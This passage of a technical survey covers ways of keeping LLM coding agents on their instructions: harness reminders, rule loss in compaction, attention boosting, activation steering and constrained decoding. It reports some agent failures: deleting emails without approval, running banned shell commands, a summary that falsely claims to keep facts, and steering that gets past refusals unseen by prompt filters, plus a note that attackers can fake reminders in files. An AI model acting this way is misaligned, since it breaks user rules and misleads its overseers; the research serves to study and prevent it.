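OpenDev at first relied entirely on its system prompt. In sessions of 30 or more tool calls, its agents finished with work undone, read file after file without acting, or gave up after an error. Bui added eight detectors rather than repeat the whole system prompt every few turns, which would have used most of the extra tokens on rules that didn't matter at that moment. Each detector is ordinary code that checks for one condition and has its own prepared reminders.

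| Condition | When the harness checks | Most reminders |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call failed and the agent did not retry | After a reply without a tool call | 3 per series of errors |
| The agent stops with tasks unfinished | After a reply without a tool call | 2 |
| The agent finishes without a summary | After a reply without a tool call | 1 |
| The agent has read five or more times in a row | After the tools have run | Not given |
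| The user has refused a tool call that the agent may try again | After the tools have run | Not given |
| The user approved a plan and the agent has not followed it | After the tools have run | 1 |
| All tasks are complete and the agent keeps working | After the tools have run | 1 |
| A helper agent has returned results that the main agent has not used | Before the next model call | Not given |

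When a detector fires, the harness looks up the reminder in a text file and fills in details such as the number of unfinished tasks. If the counter for that reminder is below its limit, the harness appends the text to the context and calls the model.

The reminder for failed tool calls has six versions, one for each common type of error. For example, if an edit fails because the file has changed, the reminder is to read the file again and retry with the current content. Bui reports, without giving figures, that these versions led to many more recoveries than an earlier message that was only an instruction to try again. This fits the experiment with simulated students, in which instructions about the particular lapse worked better than a repeat of the original ones.

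Bui illustrates the problem with an agent that stops running its tests, but none of the eight detectors checks for an edit without a test run. The system reminds the agent to run the tests only if the agent has put "run the tests" on its task list. A developer who wants to enforce testing after every edit would have to write a ninth detector.

### An agent that stops one task early

Suppose the coding agent has listed three tasks for the login bug: fix the session check, add a test for it, and run the full test suite. It completes the first two and replies, "The login bug is fixed."

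1. The reply contains no tool call, which would normally end the loop. Before accepting it, the harness checks whether the last tool call failed. It did not.
2. The harness then checks the task list and finds one unfinished task.
3. It has sent no reminder about unfinished tasks so far, so it fills in the template. The result might read, "You have 1 unfinished task: run the full test suite. Complete it before you finish."
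4. It appends this as a user message, raises the counter to 1 and calls the model again.

If the agent now runs the tests and marks the task complete, the harness inserts a different reminder, once only, that everything is done, and the agent can finish. If the agent declares completion again without running the tests, the harness inserts a second reminder. The third time it does this, the harness accepts its decision.

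Agents can also finish by calling a special completion tool. If tasks remain, the harness rejects the call and lists them, again at most twice.

These reminders all depend on records that the agent keeps itself. If the agent marks the test suite as complete without running it, it gets no reminder. A detector that searched the tool calls for the test command would catch the omission.

### Why the reminders have limits

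Before Bui added the limits, some reminders fired at every step, and agents got stuck responding to them. For example, an agent might reply that it cannot run the tests because they need a database that isn't running. Because the task is still unfinished, the harness would send the same reminder, and the agent would give the same reply. With a limit of two, this exchange would end after the second reminder.

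The limit also ends the reminders for an agent that could run the tests but doesn't. The harness cannot distinguish these cases using only the task list. Bui doesn't report trying other limits, so there is no evidence that two and three are the best values.

OpenDev treats repeated tool calls more strictly. It computes a short fingerprint of each call from the tool's name and arguments, and keeps the last 20. When the same fingerprint appears three times, the harness skips the call and adds a warning. If the agent makes the call again, the harness pauses for the user to approve or reject it. The agent gets one chance to respond to the warning before the user decides, which is a sensible order for any rule that a program can check.

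A developer can apply the same idea to the config folder. OpenDev lets developers attach their own scripts to events, and a script that runs before a tool call can block the call and return a reason to the agent. The agent gets a reminder when it tries to break the rule, and the edit doesn't happen even if the agent ignores the reminder.

### User messages or system messages

OpenDev sends its reminders under the user role. Bui reports that user messages produced "noticeably higher compliance rates" than system messages in early experiments. Bui's explanation is that, after 40 turns, another system message no longer stands out, while a user message looks like a recent event that needs a response.

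This is weak evidence, because Bui does not publish the rates, the models or the number of runs. The description of OpenDev is also inconsistent, because in a later passage the harness sends its error reminders as system messages.

Pydantic AI, a Python framework for building agents, instead has a component that sends reminders as system prompts (*System Reminders*), so they have the same authority as the developer's original instructions. Pydantic therefore tells developers to put only text they wrote themselves into these reminders. If a second model writes the text, the framework sends it under the user role, with a note that it ranks below the developer's instructions and the user's request.

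A reminder sent as a user message may be harder to overlook, but OpenAI trains its models to rank users below developers, so a developer's rule loses priority when the harness repeats it as a user message. This matters if the real user has just asked for the opposite. The best role for a reminder probably also differs between models, because companies train them on different formats. To find the best role for a given model, a developer would have to change only the role and keep the reminder's text and position the same.

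A third option is to attach the reminder to existing text. Vectara's *Reminders* describes the company's platform for building agents, where the harness adds the reminder to the end of the user's message or a tool's output. A rule about citing sources can then appear right after the search results it applies to. The model reads a reminder in the user's message as if the user had written it. A reminder in a tool's output has no authority of its own under OpenAI's rules, and an attacker can imitate it in a file or web page that the agent reads.

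### Schedules, conditions and file paths

In Pydantic AI, a reminder can fire at every $N$th model call, when a condition holds, or only when both apply, and the developer can limit how many times it fires. The reminder is transient by default, and Pydantic warns that a transient reminder "adds recency; it doesn't keep a rule in force". If it fires every five calls, for example, the model works without it on the other four.

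The developer can also make the reminder persistent, so that each copy stays in the context. A reminder to run the tests, inserted at every tenth call, would then leave 20 copies after 200 calls. The developer can avoid this with a setting that skips the reminder while an identical copy is still in the context.

With some Anthropic models, a transient reminder can disappear without the usual loss of stored computation. The harness marks the reminder as valid for one turn and leaves it in the history. When the next request arrives, Anthropic's servers hide the reminder from the model, and it then uses no tokens.

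The framework can also generate reminders. One option points the model back to the user's first request and needs no extra model call. Another has a second model write a short summary of the goal and recent activity, by default at every tenth call. A separate component has a second model judge whether the agent is on track, and adds a message only if it isn't.

Vectara justifies its reminders by claiming that an instruction from turn 1 is "effectively invisible by turn 40". This is not always true, since Gemma 4 31B followed almost all its rules throughout Gamage's debugging conversations.

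For important rules in long sessions, Vectara suggests skipping the first four to eight events (user messages or tool results), then reminding the model every three to five events. Neither company publishes measurements of how well its reminders work, so these settings are only a starting point.

Claude Code lets developers run their own programs at certain events, such as a new user message or an upcoming tool call, and add the programs' output to the context. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, Saha (2026) used this to tie notes to particular files. A note appeared when the agent first touched its file, and the program then suppressed it until the next compaction. No note appeared at the wrong time in 75 logged checks across two test runs. This method suits a rule about the config folder, because the rule would take up no space in the context until the agent touched a file there.

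### A reminder made from the agent's own evidence

The best controlled evidence comes from *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which studied coding agents that keep trying after a task has become impossible. The researchers took solvable programming tasks and added an obstacle that only a person could remove, such as source files the agent had no permission to change. Eight models usually had enough evidence of the obstacle within about eight steps. Without a way to ask for help, they then made another 39 tool calls on average.

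Giving them a tool for handing the problem to a person reduced this to about 18 calls, but Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool, even though it was instructed to. Chen and colleagues so added a monitor to the harness for this model. The monitor looks for a pattern in the tool results, such as a refused edit, a listing that shows another owner for the file, and a failed attempt to change its permissions. When the pattern is complete, the harness adds a message that lists these observations with their step numbers and asks the agent to review what it can still do. It also supplies a partly completed request for help. The agent can continue, and the same failure does not trigger the message again.

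They tested this on 102 tasks, each with five different obstacles. The monitor ran in both conditions, but the model saw its messages in only one. When an agent asked for help, a script removed the obstacle, and the agent continued with its remaining steps. The table shows the number of runs out of 102 for each obstacle.

| Obstacle | Asked for help, no reminder | Asked for help, reminder | Solved, no reminder | Solved, reminder |
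|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source files not writable | 4 | 79 | 2 | 43 |
| Source files not readable | 12 | 51 | 4 | 26 |
| Read-only file system | 2 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Full file system | 3 | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| Lost connection to the execution service | 62 | 59 | 32 | 26 |
| All five (%) | 16.3 | 42.5 | 7.6 | 21.8 |

The last obstacle, lost connections, provides a useful check on the result. The monitor recorded these failures but never sent a message about them, because a few failures aren't enough to tell whether an outage will last. Requests for help did not increase for this obstacle. For the other four combined, requests for help rose from 5% to 39%, and solved tasks rose from 2% to 21%. This pattern is hard to explain without the messages.

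Even so, the agent asked for help in fewer than half the runs. The experiment also covered only one model, chosen because it had ignored the tool. Chen and colleagues tested the message and the partly completed request only in combination, and the partly completed request may have mattered a lot, since it had already filled in part of the agent's call for help.

On 149 tasks without obstacles, the agent solved 50.3% in the original harness and 49.0% in the modified one. Chen and colleagues had decided in advance to accept a loss of at most 3 points. The measured loss was 1.3 points, but given the uncertainty in the data, the true loss could have been as large as 10.7 points, so the result did not meet their standard. No reminder appeared in any of these runs, so reminders cannot have caused the difference, and the runs don't show how much harm a false alarm would do.

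### Showing the plan before every turn

Many coding agents keep a task list, which the harness can use to remind them of the goal. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness whose components, such as planning, could be switched on and off. With planning on, the agent writes a plan first and updates it as it works. The harness shows the agent the current plan before every turn as a transient reminder, without storing it in the history.

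The table shows the results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

| Model | Solved without plan (%) | Solved with plan (%) | Cost per task without plan | Cost per task with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6 | 25.2 | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6 | 44.0 | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8 | 65.8 | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0 | 68.6 | $4.65 | $3.14 |

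Only the weakest model solved significantly more tasks with a plan. Without one, half its runs lasted no more than about five turns, and 69% ended before it had edited anything. With a plan, that share fell to 28%. For the two strongest models, the plan's main effect was to reduce cost by about 30%.

Fan and colleagues attribute most of this saving to the agent running fewer checks after editing the code, and they call the omitted checks redundant. The small drops in success could be due to chance, which is consistent with that. But the effect could be a problem for a developer who wants tests after every edit, because a plan with "run the tests" as its last item reminds the agent to test once and may lead it to test less often than it otherwise would.

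The experiment turned the planning instructions, the planning tool and the repeated display of the plan on and off together. The results show that keeping a plan can stop a weak model from giving up early, but not whether displaying the plan at every turn contributed. Adding a condition in which the agent writes a plan but sees it only once would test that.

### Notes that the agent has to fetch

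Instead of inserting reminders, a harness could store the rules and let the agent look them up. This would use less context, but agents rarely look the rules up.

Saha had Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5, add a feature to a large Java project. Before some of the runs, Saha stored four notes of relevant facts, such as where certain code was. In one run, the agent had tools for reading the notes and instructions to use them, but it made no memory calls in 114 turns. In two other runs, the harness inserted an index of the notes at the start. One of those agents opened all three notes in the index within seconds, and the other searched the notes almost immediately.

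The fourth note was missing from the index because it had exceeded the space limit. A system that inserts notes may therefore leave some out, so a rule that must always be present shouldn't share a space limit with helpful hints.

The agents that received the notes finished in 95 and 102 turns, compared with 114. With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance. The experiment shows that agents may not fetch what they need. Whether delivering notes improves the result remains unclear, because every run passed its tests, including those with no notes.

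Fan and colleagues found the same reluctance in a different setting. Their harness could replace old tool results with short markers and give the agent a tool to retrieve the originals. In 36 of 64 configurations, the agent never used the retrieval tool. When they compared configurations that differed only in whether the agent had this tool, success was higher with it in 15 cases, lower in 14 and equal in 3.

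These experiments concern facts and old output rather than rules, but agents are probably even less likely to look up rules. An agent can detect that it is missing a function's location when it needs it, but has no reason to search for a prohibition it has lost.

### Rules lost in compaction

Compaction makes delivering reminders more important because it can remove the only copy of a rule. In the email experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, summaries omitted a safety instruction, and agents then deleted emails without approval.

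A rule's position in the conversation determines whether summarization can drop it. Fan and colleagues' harness keeps the system prompt, the first description of the task and the most recent turns word for word, and summarizes only the text in between. The harness therefore preserves an instruction like "never touch the config folder" if the user writes it in the first message, but if the user adds it an hour later, it eventually moves into the part that gets summarized.

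The summary instructions in this harness cover the goal, the files touched, pending work, errors, the current state and the next step, but they have no heading for standing rules. A model could mention the rule under one of the other headings, but the instructions don't require it. Adding a heading for the user's rules, with instructions to copy them word for word, would be an easy improvement.

A second experiment by Saha suggests that it would not be a reliable one. Claude Haiku 4.5 read ten made-up facts about a project, such as a code for a freeze on new releases, and then audited files in a session long enough to force more than a hundred compactions. Saha deleted the file containing the facts so the agent could not reread it. In one run, the harness inserted the facts after every compaction.

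| | Facts given once | Facts inserted again |
|---|---|---|
| Compactions | 108 | 138 |
| Summaries with all ten facts | 2 | 53 |
| Summaries with none | 106 | 85 |
| Compactions followed by insertion of all ten | 0 | 138 |

In both runs, the first summary omitted all ten facts. In the first run, they reappeared in two summaries after a search by the agent happened to bring them up, then never appeared again. In the second run, the model left them out of 85 summaries, although they were in the text it was summarizing each time. No summary contained only some of the facts. In a pilot run, the model wrote in its summary that it had kept all ten facts, but the summary contained none of them.

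These were neutral facts, and a model may be more careful with a safety rule. The test also used a small model and only one run of each kind. But the result agrees with the email experiment, and in neither case could the harness rely on the summary to preserve a particular sentence.

A harness can avoid this dependence by storing the rule outside the conversation and reinserting it after each compaction. Claude Code does this for a project's main instruction files, which it rereads from disk, but according to Saha it doesn't restore anything that existed only in the conversation. The inserted text should be the full rule, not a pointer to it.

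Compaction can also remove reminders that the harness inserted earlier. Pydantic AI reinserts a lost persistent reminder the next time it is due. Vectara's platform restarts its schedule, so a reminder set to skip the first eight events is not inserted for another eight events after compaction. This delay does little harm if the rule is also in the system prompt, but skipping events is a bad setting if the rule isn't there.

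OpenDev saves the full conversation to a file before summarizing it, and includes the file's location in the summary so that the agent can look up what is missing. Bui calls this "effectively non-lossy". That seems optimistic for rules, because agents seldom retrieve stored text without a prompt. OpenDev does delay the problem by first removing old tool results and summarizing only when the context is 99% full.

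The insertions in Saha's experiment were short, at about 240 tokens each, but they also raised costs indirectly. Claude Code stops a run if the context repeatedly fills up again soon after compaction. The extra text made this more likely, so Saha had to limit the agent receiving it to reading smaller pieces of files. That agent used 21% more turns and cost 36% more than the other agent, though part of the increase came from confusion about its task.

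That confusion arose because the harness restored only the ten facts, which did not include the list of files in each phase of the audit. The agent gradually lost track of that list, skipped two phases and invented others. At one point it was working on "Phase 52" of a sixteen-phase audit, and its summaries carried the invented numbering forward.

Restating a rule occasionally may not be enough either. Every phase of the audit began with a prompt that banned shell commands. The agent without the inserted facts obeyed the ban until after the fifteenth summary, but then ran 260 shell commands, many to search its own session files for the lost facts. The audit had 18 phases and 108 compactions, an average of six compactions after each statement of the ban, so the agent may often have been working from a summary that omitted it. Saha tracked only the ten facts, so the results don't show whether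 the ban was missing from the agent's context or the agent ignored it.

The harness can only reinsert a rule if it has a copy. Saha stored the notes by hand, and agents left to write their own notes saved at most one per run. So a rule that a user types in passing must be captured another way, such as with the language model that Shen and colleagues used to extract rules from the conversation. If the extraction misses the sentence about the config folder, later reminders will omit it too.

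## Strengthening an instruction without adding text

Reminders take up context, and compaction can remove them. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can instead strengthen an instruction by raising the attention its tokens receive or by adjusting the model's activations during generation.

### Raising the prompt's share of attention

A layer of the network scores how well each earlier token $i$ matches the current position $t$. A softmax turns these scores into the attention weights $\alpha_{t,i}$, just as it turns the last layer's scores into token probabilities. The instruction's share of the total weight, $\pi$, tends to fall as the conversation grows.

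Li and colleagues, whose experiment with two copies of LLaMA2 linked drift to falling attention, proposed *split-softmax* to counteract the fall. It raises the system prompt's share from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha'_{t,i} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi^k}{\pi}\,\alpha_{t,i} & \text{if token } i \text{ is in the system prompt} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\,\alpha_{t,i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

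The new weights still add up to 1. Suppose the prompt has 10% of the attention and $k$ is 0.5. The prompt's new share is $0.1^{0.5}$, or about 32%, so each prompt token's weight is multiplied by 3.2 and every other token's by 0.76. Setting $k$ to 1 changes nothing, while setting it to 0 would give the prompt all the attention and leave none for the conversation.

Split-softmax needs access to the attention computation but no training. Li and colleagues tested it on LLaMA2-70B-chat against two alternatives. One reinserted the system prompt before the user's messages. The other, *classifier-free guidance*, ran the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerated the difference between the two predictions.

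All three methods lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and stronger interventions lowered it more. Li and colleagues therefore compared the methods at equal drops in score. Split-softmax kept the model to its instructions at least as well as the others overall, but repeating the prompt worked better late in the conversation. Guidance worked very well in the first round and much less well afterwards.

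The formula suggests why split-softmax did less well later. With $k$ at 0.5, when the original share falls from 10% to 1%, the adjusted share falls from 32% to 10%. The method slows the decline but doesn't stop it, whereas each repetition puts a new copy of the prompt near the end of the context.

### Giving the instruction a fixed share

Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, avoid this decline with *instruction-guided attention*. They compute attention over the instruction and over the rest of the context separately, each with its own softmax, and then mix the two results:

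$$a = w\,a_{\text{instruction}} + (1-w)\,a_{\text{context}}$$

With their setting of $w = 0.6$, the instruction always gets 60% of the attention. They also describe a simpler method, which adds a constant $b$ to the instruction's scores before the softmax. The table shows the share of attention that each formula gives an instruction, using $b = 2.3$ for the simpler method. This value multiplies the instruction's odds against the rest of the context by about ten.

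| Original share | Split-softmax, $k = 0.5$ | Constant added, $b = 2.3$ | Separate attention, $w = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 53% | 60% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 1% | 60% |

Giving an instruction a fixed share of attention is a drastic change, because the model gives it most of its attention even when generating unrelated text. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the share as the model runs, and reports better compliance with no loss of performance.

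Robinette and colleagues tested their method with 28 instructions that code could check, such as starting every response with the word "Indeed". The conversations were 10, 25 or 50 turns long. The scripted replies followed the instruction until five turns before the final question, when one reply broke it. The model wrote every reply after that one. The table shows how often its final answer followed the instruction.

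| Model | Method | 10 turns (%) | 25 turns (%) | 50 turns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 27B | None | 73.9 | 33.6 | 31.8 |
| | Instruction repeated after a lapse | 78.9 | 77.5 | 76.4 |
| | Separate attention | 83.6 | 84.6 | 81.2 |
| Gemma 7B | None | 55.0 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| | Instruction repeated after a lapse | 64.6 | 64.3 | 61.1 |
| | Separate attention | 41.1 | 42.9 | 38.9 |

In the larger model, separate attention beat the text reminder by about 5 points. In the smaller model, it hurt performance, mainly because the model often failed to give a proper answer. The text reminder helped both models and required only about 30 tokens, with no access to the model's internals.

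### Steering the internal state at every token

*Activation steering* changes the hidden state (the list of numbers a layer passes on) instead of the attention weights. *DIAL* trains a small add-on network, or adapter, to make this change for any instruction given as text.

The adapter learns from classifier-free guidance. Let $p_0$ be the model's next-token probabilities without the instruction and $p_1$ its probabilities with it. Guidance at strength $s$ uses

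$$p_s(x) \propto p_0(x)^{1-s}\,p_1(x)^{s}$$

At strength 1, the formula gives the ordinary prompted model. Suppose the coding agent would run its tests 20% of the time without the rule and 60% with it. At strength 2, the relative weights are $0.6^2/0.2 = 1.8$ for running them and $0.4^2/0.8 = 0.2$ for skipping them, so the probability of running them rises to 90%.

Guidance has to run the model twice for every token. The adapter imitates the result in a single run by changing the hidden state $h$ at one layer. At each token, it uses the instruction and the 16 most recent states to choose a direction $u$ and a threshold $\tau$. If the state has too little of that direction, the adapter adds the shortfall:

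$$h' = h + \max(\tau - \langle u, h\rangle,\, 0)\,u$$

It then adjusts the length of the result. If the state already exceeds the threshold, the adapter leaves it alone.

Training the adapter took about four GPU-hours for Gemma-2-9B and required only requests and instructions, with no example answers. The model's weights stay fixed. Each model needs its own adapter, but a new instruction needs no further training. With the adapter, the model kept 96% to 99% of its normal speed when serving requests, compared with 41% to 86% for guidance.

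### Ten turns with and without steering

*DIAL* also included the adapter in its ten-turn test of whether a model keeps bringing a concept into its replies. Judge models scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the scores for concept, relevance to the request and fluency.

| How the model received the concept | Concept, turn 1 | Concept, turn 2 | Concept, turn 10 | Overall, turn 10 |
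|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the first message only | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Adapter at every token | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Text in every message | – | – | 1.27 | 1.34 |
| Text in every message, plus adapter | – | – | 1.62 | 1.47 |

Steering with the adapter lasted much longer than stating the concept once, but that comparison favours the adapter, which has the instruction available at every token. Stating the concept in every message is a fairer comparison, and by turn 10 it did almost twice as well as the adapter. Combining the two methods worked best.

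A version of the adapter trained with unrelated earlier turns in its context did much better, with overall scores between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout. It worked about as well as repeating the text and took 12 GPU-hours to train.

*DIAL* also tested a fine-tuned model that reads the concept and strength from a line of text at the start of its reply. When only the first reply had this line, the model lost the concept from turn 2 onward. A version trained with earlier turns had the same problem, and its overall score at turn 10 was 0.12. Steering at every token therefore seems to matter more here than the training method.

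The published scores don't separate fluency by turn. But the overall score is a harmonic mean, which a low score on any component pulls down, and it rose from 1.34 to 1.47 when the adapter was added to repeated text. So the adapter probably did not badly damage fluency in these replies.

### When the push is too strong

Stronger steering reduced coherence in *DIAL*'s tests of seven personas, such as "humorous" and "optimistic". On Ministral-8B, steering at strength 2 scored 86.7 out of 100 for persona expression, nearly the same as the 86.9 for a prompt. However, coherence was only 44.7 with steering, compared with 78.2 with the prompt. At strength 1, coherence was 81.5, but the persona score was 48.3.

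Strong steering also works better for some rules than others. With the instruction in the prompt, Gemma-2-9B followed 89.5% of rules that required a particular word at an exact position. Adding the adapter at strength 2 lowered this to 50.0%, but raised compliance with punctuation rules from 90.9% to 98.5%. Constant steering can keep commas out of a whole answer, but it seems to interfere with a rule that applies at only one point. It may therefore also work poorly for "Run the tests after every edit", which applies only at particular moments.

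Too much attention to the instruction can make the answer incoherent. When Robinette and colleagues raised $w$ to 0.8, Gemma 7B began one answer with "Indeed, the word" and then repeated "exorbit" dozens of times. The checker marked this as compliant because it tested only the first word. Compliance scores were higher at 0.8 and 1.0 than at 0.6, so a developer who chose the setting by compliance alone would have picked one that produced gibberish.

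Steering can also weaken a model's refusals. Phi-4-14B refused to adopt an evil persona when prompted to, but steering without the prompt raised its score for that persona from 0 to 24.4. Because the instruction never appears in the context, a filter that checks only the prompt would miss it.

### Limiting drift along a persona direction

A more cautious approach pushes the model only when it leaves its normal range. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed this approach to limit drift from a model's usual character. They had models answer questions in 275 roles, such as a consultant or a ghost, and averaged the hidden states for each role. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average role to the model's default behaviour.

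In conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed near the Assistant end during coding and writing. They drifted away from it when a simulated user discussed emotional problems or asked about the model's own nature. To limit this, Lu and colleagues used *activation capping*:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0)$$

Here $v$ is the axis and $\tau$ is a fixed minimum. If the minimum is 5 and the state measures 3 along the axis, capping adds 2. If it measures 7, capping changes nothing. Capping is the same operation as the adapter's push, except that the direction and threshold don't depend on an instruction.

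Lu and colleagues applied the cap at 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The cap cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that asked the models to play characters likely to comply with harmful requests. Performance did not fall overall on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly.

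These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using the same kinds of test. Without the cap, the prompts succeeded in 65% to 88% of cases across the three models, so a 60% reduction still leaves many harmful responses. The benchmarks also don't show whether capping spoils legitimate role-play, which requires a model to move away from its usual character.

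Capping doesn't require changing the weights, but someone has to find the axis and suitable layers for each model. It also can't enforce an arbitrary rule, such as a ban on editing the config folder, because an agent can break the rule while still sounding like a helpful assistant.

### What success says about the cause

Raising attention to an instruction can restore compliance even when lost attention did not cause the drift, because the extra attention can outweigh some other cause. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) models instruction following as a competition between the instruction's rules and rules that the model derives from the rest of its context. The model violates the instruction when the competing rules dominate, and extra attention to the instruction makes its rules dominate again. The competing rules could come from a long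 history, a conflicting request or the model's own mistakes.

Gemma2 27B complied 31.8% of the time after a planted lapse, compared with 63.6% after 50 turns in a separate test without one. Much of the failure therefore probably came from the bad example set by the lapse and the replies that followed it, but separate attention raised compliance to 81.2%.

Robinette and colleagues found that earlier replies strongly affected compliance in other models too. When the instruction appeared only in the first of 50 turns, Llama3 70B complied 77.5% of the time if all its earlier replies had complied and 16.1% if none had. Repeating the instruction in every user message raised these figures to 85.4% and 31.4%, leaving a gap of 54 percentage points.

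The adapter provides evidence that dilution isn't the only cause. It reads the instruction alongside just 16 recent states, so a longer conversation doesn't dilute the instruction, yet the concept score fell from 1.55 to 0.69. Training with earlier turns largely prevented the decline, which suggests that the original adapter had not learned to steer a model mid-conversation.

Persona drift also seems to depend on more than conversation length. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a reply's position on the Assistant Axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. A long conversation may therefore cause this kind of drift mainly by leading to messages that would have had a similar effect earlier.

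A sharper test of dilution would restore the instruction's share of the model's attention to its starting level, and no higher. If compliance then returned to its initial level, dilution would be enough to explain the drop, while any remaining gap would have to come from something else in the conversation. Split-softmax and separate attention can both raise the share far above its starting level, so their success doesn't show whether dilution alone explains the drop in compliance.

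## How constrained decoding blocks forbidden tokens

Unlike steering, constrained decoding leaves the network as it is and blocks forbidden tokens at the last step of choosing each token. This works the same way however long the conversation gets, so the rule doesn't weaken.

### From a schema to a set of permitted tokens

Developers usually write the rule as a grammar, which defines all valid outputs, or as a JSON schema, which lists the fields of an object and the values each can take. Suppose the coding agent has to report its test run as an object with one field, "passed", which must be true or false. If the schema allows no spaces, the only valid outputs are `{"passed":true}` and `{"passed":false}`.

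Software first compiles the schema into a *state machine*, which reads the output one character at a time and moves from state to state. The current state determines which characters can come next. After the colon, for example, the machine accepts only "t" or "f".

The model writes tokens, however, and a token can contain several characters. The program permits a token if the machine can read all of it and still reach a complete output afterwards. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) expresses this as a set. If $L$ contains all valid outputs and $x_{<t}$ is the output so far, the permitted tokens are

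$$A_t = \{v : x_{<t}\,v\,y \in L \text{ for some continuation } y\}$$

The program then removes all other tokens and rescales the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1:

$$q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{Z_t} & \text{if } x_t \in A_t \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad Z_t = \sum_{v \in A_t} p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $p$ is the model's own probability and $Z_t$ is the total probability of the permitted tokens. In practice, the program sets the scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity, so the softmax gives them zero probability and rescales the others. Developers call this *masking*.

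The table follows one run with the test-report schema. For simplicity, the model gives all its probability to the tokens shown.

| Output so far | Model's probabilities | After masking | Token picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `Yes` 50%, `{"` 30%, `{` 20% | `{"` 60%, `{` 40% | `{"` |
| `{"` | `passed` 70%, `result` 30% | `passed` 100% | `passed` |
| `{"passed` | `":` 95%, `_all` 5% | `":` 100% | `":` |
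| `{"passed":` | `null` 60%, `true` 30%, `false` 10% | `true` 75%, `false` 25% | `true` |
| `{"passed":true` | `}` 90%, `,` 10% | `}` 100% | `}` |

After the closing bracket, the only permitted token is the one that ends the output. In the fourth step, the model gave the highest score to `null`, the JSON word for a missing value, but the mask removed it because the schema doesn't allow it.

Checking every vocabulary entry at every step would be slow. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, avoided this by running each token through the machine in advance, from every state in which it could begin, and storing the results in an index. During generation, the program only has to look up the current state.

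JSON allows brackets nested to any depth, and a machine with a fixed number of states cannot match them. For such grammars, the software adds a stack, a list of the brackets that are still open. Whether some tokens are allowed depends on the stack as well as the state, so the software has to check those tokens during generation. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *XGrammar-2* that their software does all this with almost no delay.

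### How masking changes the mix of answers

Masking guarantees a valid output, but it can make an unlikely output common. Suppose the model starts with token a 90% of the time and with token b 10% of the time. Without the mask, it would go on to a valid ending with probability 0.01 after a and 0.9 after b. The mask permits both tokens because both can lead to a valid output, so 90% of outputs still start with a. The mask then forces all of these to a valid ending, which the model would otherwise have reached only 1% of the time after a.

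Another way to get a valid output is *rejection sampling*, in which the model writes freely and a program discards invalid outputs until a valid one appears. The probability that a free attempt takes the a route and ends validly is $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$. The probability for the b route is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. The a route therefore makes up only $0.009/0.099$, about 9%, of the valid outputs.

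Rejection sampling keeps valid outputs in the proportions in which the unconstrained model writes them. To get the same proportions token by token, a program would have to use

$$q^*(v \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(v \mid x_{<t})\;c(x_{<t}v)}{\sum_u p(u \mid x_{<t})\;c(x_{<t}u)}$$

where $c$ is the probability that the model, writing freely from that point, would produce a valid output. In the example, $c$ is 0.01 after a and 0.9 after b. Masking in effect replaces every $c$ above zero with 1. Calculating $c$ exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is impractical for a neural network.

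In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) found the distortion in a real model. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. They then applied a grammar that accepts 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. Under the mask, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because any string that began with 0 had to become 00000.

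Whether such a distortion makes answers worse depends on the baseline. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove that masking never lowers the probability of the correct answer below that of a single unconstrained attempt, provided that the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the constraint permits the correct answer. In the example with a and b, if every valid ending on the right route counts as correct, the chances of a correct answer are as follows.

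| Right route | One free attempt | Masking | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9% | 90% | 9% |
| b | 9% | 10% | 91% |

If the right answer is *b*, masking is slightly better than one unconstrained attempt and far worse than trying again until an output is valid. If the right answer is *a*, masking is best. The proportions from rejection sampling are therefore worth restoring only when the model's probabilities are a good guide to the right answer.

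Rejection sampling would need about ten attempts per valid output in this example, and it often needs many more. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B write test files for a database program, and only 2 of 500 unconstrained attempts fit the grammar.

### Grammar-aligned decoding

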